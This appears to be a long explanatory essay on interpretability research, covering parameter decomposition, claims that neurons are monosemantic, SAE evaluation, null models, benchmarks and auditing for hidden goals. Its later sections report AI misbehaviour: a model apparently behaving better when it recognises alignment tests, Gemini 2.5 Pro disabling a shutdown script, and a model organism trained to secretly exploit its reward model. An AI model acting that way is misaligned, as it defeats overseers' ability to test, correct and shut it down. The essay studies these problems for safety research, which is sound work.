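Lee Sharkey began this line of work at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, and continued it at Goodfire, an American interpretability company. He thinks that dictionaries lose something important. The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* explains the problem with the days of the week. In some networks the days lie in a circle on a single plane, so that a rotation turns each day into the next. An SAE could have one entry for each day, but the list of entries would not show the circle or the rotation.

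The weights carry out the rotation, so Sharkey's team takes the weights as its starting point. What comes out is a set of parts, each of them a set of weights too, which should meet three aims. They should be faithful, meaning that they add up to the original weights. They should be minimal, so that the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input. And each part should be simple. A tiny layer shows why all three are necessary. It doubles its first input and reverses the sign of its second, and its weights, with a semicolon between the rows, split like this:

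W = [2 0; 0 −1] = [2 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 −1]

An input of (3, 0) needs only the doubling part. Splitting W into two identical halves would be just as faithful, but minimality rules it out because every input would then need both halves. Leaving W in one piece satisfies minimality, since every input would need exactly one part, but it fails simplicity because that piece performs two separate operations. Simplicity is usually measured by the rank of the matrix, the number of independent directions it can produce. W has rank 2, while the doubling part and the other part each have rank 1.

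In January 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues, including Sharkey, published the original version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. For each input, the method estimates how much every part affects the output, runs the network with only the most important parts, and adjusts the parts until the output matches the original network's. They tried it on a network like Elhage and colleagues' earlier one, which represented five features in two dimensions, and it recovered one part for each feature. But every part was as large as the whole network, so storing a thousand parts took a thousand times the memory. The method was also sensitive to its settings, such as how many parts to keep for each input.

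The stochastic version, which Lucius Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published at Goodfire in June 2025, uses much smaller parts. Each has rank 1, so it detects one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. For every input, a small extra network gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the part by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 always keeps its full strength. One with importance 0 gets a random strength, and the output should stay the same whatever that strength is. In the tiny layer, an input of (3, 0) gives (6, 0) however much of the sign-reversing part remains. Training lowers the importances as far as it can without changing the output.

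Setting the unimportant parts to random strengths is a harder test than deleting them. If two parts add 5 and −5 to the same number, deleting both changes nothing, so both would look unimportant. Giving each a random strength would usually stop them from cancelling out, which would change the output.

The researchers tested this version on somewhat larger and deeper toy networks whose correct parts they already knew. Later in 2025 Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs adapted it to transformers and applied it to GPT-2 Small, finding parts for concepts such as golf and basketball. GPT-2 Small is the largest model in these three papers, with about 124 million weights. Qwen3-32B, the open Alibaba model in the latest dispute, has more than 250 times as many. Some mechanisms consist of several rank-1 parts, so researchers have to work out which parts belong together and then, as with SAEs, what each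 group does.

Goodfire isn't relying on this method alone. Its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that researchers will need more than one tool. He would use parameter decomposition for attention, which circuit tracing leaves unexplained. For the residual stream, he would use a tool that finds groups of related directions. He thinks the MLPs are already fairly tractable.

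### Back to the neuron

Researchers had started to reconsider neurons before Goodfire made its claim. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. This result removes one reason for training a dictionary first, even if individual neurons have more than one meaning.

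On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had worked with Olah on the early image-model circuits, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* at Goodfire. In the essay, which he describes as a working hypothesis, he argues that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

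A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. With a ReLU there is only a positive side, but neurons in most current language models multiply two scores together:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here x is the neuron's input, and g and u are two lists of weights. The SiLU is a smoother version of the ReLU, so the first score works like a gate that is mostly open or shut. The second score can be positive or negative. If the gate score is 2, the SiLU gives about 1.76, and a second score of 3 or −3 gives an activation of about 5.3 or −5.3. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. A positive activation pushes the stream along w and a negative one pushes it the opposite way, so it makes sense to describe the two cases separately. Separate descriptions also raise the count, because a neuron with two unrelated poles can count as two clean ones.

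### The cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata's best-known example is the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, for years the standard illustration of a polysemantic neuron. He now thinks it detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

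The flames and the dobermann matter more than the cats and cars, because with enough ingenuity one can find something in common between almost any set of objects. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account, imagines a neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, then suggests that Italy manufactures them all. The example illustrates both Cammarata's insight and how easily a researcher could fool themselves. An explanation deserves some trust when it correctly predicts what else will activate the neuron and what won't.

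Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it starts to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would see two triggers that seem unrelated, but each step was a reasonable extension of the last.

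The newsletter thezvi quotes another case from the essay, in which a neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to base64 web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words, and the Bengali also fit the pattern.

### What this means for superposition

Recursive generalization and superposition give opposite explanations for why one neuron responds to several different things. According to recursive generalization, the network groups things that are related, so finding out how they are related explains the neuron. Under superposition, the things are unrelated and the grouping explains nothing, so researchers need a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a similar tool to separate them.

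The two accounts also differ on small networks. If superposition is right, neurons in a smaller network should mix more unrelated things. Cammarata expects them to cover broader concepts, so that one neuron handles all cars where a larger network has separate neurons for different kinds. To test this, he retrained InceptionV1 with changes to its architecture that help the later layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but he reports that 99 to 100 percent are in the new version. He also reports that networks across a 300-fold range of sizes remained largely interpretable, with broader concepts in the smaller ones.

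This is his strongest evidence against superposition in image models, because he changed the conditions and observed the result instead of just reinterpreting old pictures. It would be stronger if people who didn't know which network a neuron came from had judged whether it was interpretable.

Cammarata has also withdrawn an important piece of the original evidence. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, apparently so that later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

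None of this refutes what Elhage and colleagues found with their toy networks, which is that superposition can happen and when it helps the network. In their basic experiments the features occurred independently of each other, so there were no related features to group together. That leaves open whether superposition explains most polysemantic neurons in networks trained on real data, and Cammarata may be right about that.

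Even then, language models would still have superposition. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or about 1.6 million neurons, and they all write to a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions. If most of these neurons represent different features, the residual stream must hold far more features than it has dimensions, which is superposition by definition. Clean neurons would let researchers avoid untangling superposition in the MLPs, but wouldn't help much with attention, which reads from the residual stream.

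### What the 90 percent measures

In an OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023, only 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure. As thezvi points out, that figure isn't directly comparable with the new one of 90 percent. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron, wrote an explanation, and then predicted the neuron's activations from that explanation alone. A neuron counted only if the predictions tracked the real values closely. The 2026 audit tests whether a pole has one main job. It also covers a newer and much larger model, uses better tools, and counts poles instead of neurons.

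A comparison on the same model removes one of these differences. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and, using current AI tools, judged that about 70 percent of 500 randomly chosen neurons have one main meaning. The margin of error for a sample of 500 is about 4 percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the rise. The looser standard could explain some of it, and scoring the new explanations by the 2023 method would show how much.

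Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. His main objection is that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. People at OpenAI were much more excited. One employee, Dean Ball, said it might be among the most important days in deep learning history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was discussing a deal with Goodfire.

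Cammarata acknowledges that the number depends on how far the auditor goes into weak activations and on whether, say, similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. His tool also wrongly listed some of that neuron's jobs as unrelated. These often turned out to be predicting that "boat" comes next, which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. When he examined smaller sets more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97 percent were not arbitrary mixtures. He kept a headline figure partly because early readers felt lost without one, but he thinks *why* things share a neuron matters much more than how many do.

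That answer is reasonable if the aim is to understand how networks learn, but it is less helpful to an auditor. A label is useful to the extent that it helps the auditor predict when the neuron will be active and what will happen when it is. A loose label could fail at this even if the neuron's functions are all related.

### The companion paper

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests descriptions in this way. The essay reports similar results in models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and refers readers to the companion paper for details. But that paper, published on 10 November, examines a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

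Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, rather than asking whether the texts that activate it look alike. They grouped the results into modes, or distinct roles the neuron plays. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for "tornado". They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

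AI research agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them for other models to use. With these descriptions, a judge could distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. That test is fairly easy for a neuron that responds to Colorado, for example, since most random text has nothing to do with the state. Passages about Utah and Wyoming would be harder to rule out. For a tougher test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. The descriptions also let a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

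These explanations work best when neurons fire strongly, so their value depends heavily on whether weak activations matter. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' activations to zero for each token, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent.

An outside team has since checked how far that result extends. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, kept the 2.9 percent limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to stay within it. In larger models the *share* was smaller. In Google's Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. The *number* rose anyway:

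| Model family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The number of neurons seems more relevant than the share for explaining a whole network. A full account of how the largest Gemma 3 model handles one token would include 286,000 neurons, and nobody can keep track of that many, even if every one has a perfect label. Goodfire's figure also leaves out an expert that is always on. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8 percent.

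Mixture-of-experts models may also be unusually favourable for this kind of study. Herbst, Wermter and Lee found in *The Expert Strikes Back* that neurons in experts are consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, whereas Cammarata found the two kinds roughly similar. The router may be part of the reason. If it sends an expert only one kind of token, the expert's neurons will look selective partly because they never receive any other. inneratom-ai found signs of this in two models, where sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. They haven't run this check on Goodfire's model, and they warn that its router depends much less on what the token is.

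### Has anyone replicated it?

No independent team appears to have repeated the 90 percent audit by the start of December 2026. Five people at Goodfire, including Cammarata, wrote the companion paper. inneratom-ai tested only the claim about sparsity, in a first post on the forum LessWrong on 28 November, and announced a labelling study that will test the 90 percent figure.

The closest thing to outside support is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), by Shone and Dunlap, who did the work at Anthropic. They look at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the Gospel writer John. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but it adds "John" to the output in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts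 at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

That result can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 2 to 4 percent. A neuron that adds one concept on one input and an unrelated concept on another would pass this test, because it never adds both at once. Still, a different team with a different method and model also found that neurons are easier to read than most researchers had assumed. Facts were less straightforward. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented something related to it.

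*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* also tested practical uses for neurons. Neurons picked by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. These results are quite good for a method that needs no training of its own.

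The larger hope is to explain every part of a network. Cammarata compares interpretability to a jigsaw, in which placing each piece limits where the others can go. Understanding a whole network might then be easier than looking for "deception" among unidentified neurons, especially since deception probably consists of many smaller parts. Understanding whole networks might even be most of what the field needs, though Cammarata calls this idea highly speculative.

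Nanda's worry about how harmless pieces might combine applies to clean neurons too. In the example Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Qwen3-32B's 1.6 million neurons form about 1.3 trillion pairs, even before counting larger groups. Cammarata would presumably reply that the connections between neurons rule out most of these combinations. But by his own estimate, about 65,000 to 130,000 of the model's 3.3 million poles are not yet understood, and an auditor looking for a hidden goal couldn't assume the goal lay outside them.

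## How interpretability results are tested

A neat label may still be wrong, and the standard warning about this comes from brain science. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran the usual analysis, which found places in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for it. At the usual threshold, one comparison in 20 looks significant by chance, so 1,000 comparisons would give about 50 false positives.

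*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on an untrained copy of BERT with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations still correlated with whether the sentence was favourable, and a simple probe could predict this with some success. Correcting for the number of comparisons would remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because even a random network turns different words into different lists of numbers, and a probe can learn that the list for "awful" is a bad sign. The activations do contain information about whether a sentence is favourable, but it comes from the input words rather than from anything the network has learned.

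Several incompatible explanations may also fit the same network equally well, just as an SAE can rebuild the activations for "short" in two equally accurate ways. No statistical correction can fix this problem, and interventions don't always resolve it. If a network has two mechanisms that can each produce a behaviour, a researcher who finds one of them may take it for the only one. *The Dead Salmons* cites work by Méloux and colleagues, who searched toy networks exhaustively and found many conflicting explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks.

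### Ratings and reconstruction scores

The easiest test is to rate how well an explanation of a dictionary entry predicts which passages activate it. A language model now usually does the rating. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the model under study uses the entry for anything.

Average scores can also be misleading. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an extreme case. As an illustration, suppose 9,000 of a dictionary's 10,000 entries each respond to one particular pair of words and have perfect explanations, while the other 1,000 are unintelligible. The average score is 0.9. But if a typical token activates one of the clear entries and 99 of the unintelligible ones, a reader will understand only 1 percent of the entries active on that token. Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average that weights each entry by how often it is active.

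Reconstruction scores measure how much of the original survives when the SAE rebuilds it. A common one is

loss recovered = (H\* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the model's prediction error with its own activations, H\* is the error with the rebuilt ones, and H₀ is the error when the activations are all set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10, the score is 7.6/8, or 95 percent. That sounds excellent mainly because setting a whole layer to zero does so much damage.

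A high score doesn't show that the SAE has found the right features either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations made from 3,200 features they had chosen, in a space of 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were far more common than others, as in real text. Four popular SAE designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the features they found were common ones, which is a problem for an auditor, who is probably looking for something rare.

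The artificial setting may be too harsh. It had one active feature for every five dimensions, while the SAEs in the team's main comparison on a real model used about one for every 14. When all the features were equally common, one design recovered 99.9 percent of them, so recovery is possible. But another design recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features while explaining about 67 percent of the variance, and that score alone would not have revealed the failure.

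### Changing the model

Interventions are a stronger test because they check whether the model uses what the researcher has found. For example, researchers have adapted RAVEL, a test by Jing Huang and colleagues, for SAEs. They try to make a model answer that Paris is in Japan by replacing some of the SAE feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should still answer that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the intended change happens and how well the other facts survive.

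Passing an intervention test rules out many other explanations, but an explanation can still pass for the wrong reason. *The Dead Salmons* cites work in which patching part of the activations changed the output through a pathway other than the one under study. It also cites work on circuits that depend on small choices in the experiment or don't carry over to new inputs. The usual remedy is to test a wider range of interventions, each chosen because the rival explanations predict different results for it.

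### Comparison with a null model

Researchers can also run the whole method on a null model, which contains nothing for the method to find. Null models of neural networks are very easy to make, since anyone with the weights can replace them with random numbers.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared trained and randomized versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The random weights had the same mean and spread as the originals. The researchers trained SAEs on both versions and had a language model explain and score 100 entries from each SAE. In the larger models, the scores for the trained and random versions were very similar. In a separate control, the researchers fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every token, so a repeated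 word had a different input each time. The scores fell almost to chance, which shows that the scoring can detect nonsense.

The labels on the random networks may well be correct. Most words are rare, and a random network can preserve this sparseness, so an SAE may find an entry that is active only for "Tuesday", and the entry's label may get a perfect score. The score is therefore not evidence that the network learned something.

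Heap and colleagues found a measure that does distinguish trained models from random ones, the entropy of an entry's activity across tokens. An entry that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In random models the entries mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that ratings could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer gap in small models. The usual ratings therefore seem least informative for large models, which are the ones people care about most.

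Korznikov and colleagues kept the real model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, the directions in the dictionary were random and never changed. In another, the encoder weights that determine when an entry is active were random. In a third, the directions started out random and had to stay close to where they began. These restricted SAEs did nearly as well as normal ones on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google:

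| Test | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated rating | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without others (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most worrying, because it comes from an intervention. In the third version, though, each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees and still be "close". That leaves considerable room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions, where random directions are almost at right angles. The result shows that a score of 0.90 means little unless it is compared with the 0.87 that a partly random dictionary gets, but it doesn't show that SAEs find nothing.

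The right null model depends on the claim. Comparison with a randomly weighted model is a weak test of a claim to have found deception, since almost any feature of English would pass it. A better comparison might be an earlier version of the same model, from before the training that supposedly made it deceptive.

### Beating the simplest alternative

A method that passes all these tests could still be useless if something simpler does the same job. In March 2025, after DeepMind's interpretability team had put a great deal of work into SAEs, Smith and colleagues tested them against simpler methods. They chose a task that people outside interpretability care about, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful.

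The researchers mixed harmful requests with harmless ones. They disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks and included harmless prompts that only looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. The 3,850 test examples used different disguises and came from different sources than the 4,046 training examples. The team expected SAEs to do well on the test set because a classifier built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

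The simple alternative was a linear probe on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Its score was the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 1.0 on both the training data and new prompts of the same kind, and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. No single SAE entry could fit the training data. A combination of about 20 could, and it also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar ones, where it was supposed to have the advantage. Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

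Some of the useful information was missing entirely from the SAE's reconstructed activations. A linear probe trained on them scored only 0.0018 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

The probe scored 0.999, which left SAEs almost no room to do better. The SAEs had also helped the probe, because the team learned from an SAE entry for question marks that only the harmless examples contained questions. They fixed the data before training the probe, which might otherwise have learned to detect question marks. Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a probe at this task, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts.

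But other negative results arrived at about the same time. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match SAEs even at spotting accidental patterns in a dataset. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being repeatedly "initially tricked by promising results", until they looked harder for a good baseline and the improvement disappeared. DeepMind's team made SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool for exploration, which is reasonable because training a probe requires knowing what to look for.

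### Three benchmarks from 2025

A result on one task can be a fluke, and researchers can choose tasks that suit their method. Three groups tried to fix these problems in early 2025 with shared tests.

AxBench measures how well a method can detect a concept in a model's activations and how well it can steer the model towards it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. For steering, a language model gives each answer three marks from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

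S = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives an overall score of 0, so a model that talks only about the Golden Gate Bridge scores badly. Prompting, or asking the model in words, was the best method for steering, followed by fine-tuning. The best method for detecting a concept used the difference between the average activations with and without it. SAEs were not competitive at steering or detection.

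AxBench was partly unfair to SAEs. It took its concepts from existing labels for SAE entries, so an entry with a bad label was tested on a concept it didn't represent. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose and label the entries, and SAEs then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of parameters. The dictionary evidently contained better directions than AxBench had found. But this method gives up the main attraction of an SAE, which is that it needs no labelled examples.

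Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs for *SAEBench* and compared them on eight measures, from reconstruction to removing a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. Improvements on the usual measures didn't reliably lead to better results on practical ones. For example, Matryoshka SAEs, a newer design, were slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at keeping separate concepts in separate entries, and their lead grew with the size of the dictionary. Simpler methods beat every SAE on several of the tasks.

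*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark that tests interpretability methods on two kinds of problem, using four tasks and five models. The first is to find the circuit responsible for a task. The benchmark measures how much of the model's behaviour is preserved by circuits of many sizes, so a method can't score well just by including most of the model. The second is to find where the model stores a particular variable, then change it and see whether the output changes as predicted. The best method for the second was distributed alignment search, which learns the location from labelled examples. SAE features did no better than plain neurons, a result that seems more interesting since Cammarata's essay.

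Later that year a workshop used MIB for a public competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods helped to find circuits, and that more flexible, non-linear methods did substantially better at finding variables. The improvement in finding variables needs to be checked against a null model, because *The Dead Salmons* cites a proof of concept by Sutter and colleagues in which methods of this general type also produced explanations for random networks.

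No benchmark had clearly replaced these three by the end of November 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey from that month, describes the field's standards as still evolving and proposes a framework with five dimensions. The more important change in 2026 may be that researchers now have random baselines, which they can add to any benchmark.

### The pragmatic position

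In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* drew on the team's experience with SAEs to recommend that researchers start with an important safety problem and then choose a proxy task. A proxy task is something they can measure on today's models that would count as progress on the problem. The paper advised trying the easiest methods first, such as prompting, probes or reading the model's written reasoning, and inventing something complicated only if those fail. The team said it had spent much of 2024 improving SAE reconstruction scores without knowing what error would be low enough.

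Its main example is an audit at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0 percent of the company's existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They had found the direction with a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. This is a good example, provided the extra misbehaviour is what the model would do if it did not recognise that it was being tested, and not a side effect of changing its activations. The DeepMind team calls this a core difficulty of such work.

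Sometimes the easiest method is to read the model's reasoning and clarify its instructions, without studying its internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that was meant to shut it down, the team found that its reasoning showed confusion about whether to finish its maths problems first. They told it that shutting down took priority, and it complied every time.

Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that catches only models that think "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every model that lies competently. Google DeepMind therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways in which success on the proxy might not mean success at the real goal. It also suggests spending about two weeks on open-ended exploration before looking for a task to validate it.

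Some people found this much too cautious. A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* imagined Newton or Darwin having to say in advance how their theories would change the world, and to drop any plan that wouldn't work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. The post concedes that the critics might be right about breakthroughs and that some of the field should do undirected work, but says that too many people already prefer undirected work.

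In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford offers critics some evidence that understanding models has had practical benefits. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of looking inside image classifiers to build a better one. Potts also lists the better architectures that came from studying how models copy text, a result Segerie had counted as a danger. But these are gains in capability, and they don't show that understanding models makes them safer.

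### The ambitious position

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argued for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* the same month, speaking for himself rather than the company. He compares seeking this understanding to debugging software. A programmer can add print statements and learn a little from each run, or open a debugger and see at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future AI to be very different from current models, so a fix that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning. Someone who knows why the fix works has a chance of predicting when it will fail.

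Gao agrees with the pragmatists that research needs measurable progress, but he would measure the explanations themselves. One test replaces a model's activations with values predicted from the written explanations and checks whether the model still works. (Tigges and colleagues later did something like this for single neurons, though only for strong activations.) Another test checks whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. All existing methods score exactly zero on the strictest versions, so researchers use weaker ones and try to progress to stricter ones. He admits this creates bad incentives, because a more rigorous result may look no more impressive than an older, sloppier one.

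As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's results with the circuit, identified in 2022, that GPT-2 uses to complete the sentence about John and Mary. That circuit has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or at least 1,500 in total, and it leaves out the multilayer perceptrons. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their test is also somewhat stricter, because it replaces everything outside the circuit with its average over the whole range of training text instead of just the text for that task.

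Gao's team trained new models to have few connections, while the 2022 circuit came from a model that already existed. Gao thinks the approach could extend to existing models, and that researchers would learn how to understand GPT-2 from a fully understood GPT-1. Until someone extends the approach to existing models, the comparison shows that researchers can build a small model that is easy to understand, but not that they can understand existing models more easily.

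One commenter doubted that the goal makes sense, arguing that answering a question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in it changes the answer, and that no person can hold that much detail in mind. If the goal is only to give better answers than simpler methods do, the commenter couldn't see what made it ambitious. Another commenter argued that the pragmatic approach is limited because developers who keep optimising against a warning signal favour models that hide whatever triggers it, and that a deeper understanding might let developers fix the cause.

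Much of this disagreement is about whether better explanations eventually become more useful. SAEBench is evidence that they don't, at least for the weak measures it tested, though Gao could reply that this is why he wants stronger measures. The ambitious side would have a much better case if someone used an explanation of an existing model that had passed a strict causal test to predict a failure that probes and prompting had missed. The case would be stronger still if the same understanding applied to the next generation of models when a simpler fix had stopped working. If probes and steering vectors keep working from one generation to the next, and more complicated methods still only match them, the pragmatists are probably right. So far the direct comparisons favour the pragmatists, but they mostly involve SAEs and tasks with labelled data.

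### Review and replication

Much of this evidence never went through a journal. In 2024 Google DeepMind began publishing progress updates, modelled on Anthropic's monthly ones, for small investigations, replications and negative results that didn't meet its bar for a paper. It released the SAE results of March 2025 this way. That has been good for the field, because negative results are hard to publish and these changed what people worked on. But the company decides what to release, and nobody outside it has to approve the methods first.

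Commenters on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong do some of the work of reviewers. Their comments are quick and public, and often come from people who know the subject well. But no one is assigned to write them or required to answer them. One long thread under DeepMind's post moved from interpretability to whether virtue or calculation makes for better strategy.

Some interpretability work is formally reviewed. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted both SAEBench and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues in 2025. The BlackboxNLP workshop runs its competition with a public leaderboard. Barez and colleagues colour-code the representative works in their survey to show which are formally published and which are not peer-reviewed. They also released notebooks that reproduce key findings, so readers can at least rerun worked examples.

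Replication is patchier. The disappointing results for SAEs are probably the best-replicated finding discussed here, since they cover probing, steering and removing knowledge. But they are less independent than they look, because some of the studies share authors. Neel Nanda co-wrote DeepMind's post, SAEBench and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, and Atticus Geiger co-wrote both AxBench and MIB. The two null-model papers come from separate teams in Britain and Russia, which makes their agreement more convincing. However, most of the main comparisons in Korznikov and colleagues' paper use a single training run per setting, with three runs at one setting to check how much the results vary.

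Psychology had a similar crisis when many of its published findings turned out to be false positives. Psychologists responded by using larger samples and registering their hypotheses before collecting data. *The Dead Salmons* recommends that interpretability researchers state in advance what they want to explain, report their uncertainty and test against an explicit null model. They have an advantage over psychologists because they can make an exact copy of the model they are studying, scramble it and run the experiment again.

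## Searching a trained model for hidden goals

Researchers can scramble a model's weights to test whether a method finds things that aren't there. To test whether it misses something real, they need a model with a known flaw. They usually train a model to have the flaw and call it a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists breed for study. Most of the evidence on whether interpretability can find hidden goals comes from these models, and a smaller part comes from audits of commercial models before release.

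A full audit has four steps. The auditor forms a suspicion, looks for evidence of it in the model's internals, changes those internals to test the idea, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, described earlier, went through all four. When the researchers subtracted the direction associated with being tested, the model misbehaved more. Many audits stop after the second step, which leaves the auditor with a plausible but untested explanation.

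### The auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which tested human auditors on a model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly aimed for high scores from its reward model. A reward model is a second network that scores answers during training, in place of human judges. If its scoring has quirks, a model that exploits them can earn high scores with answers that are worse for the user.

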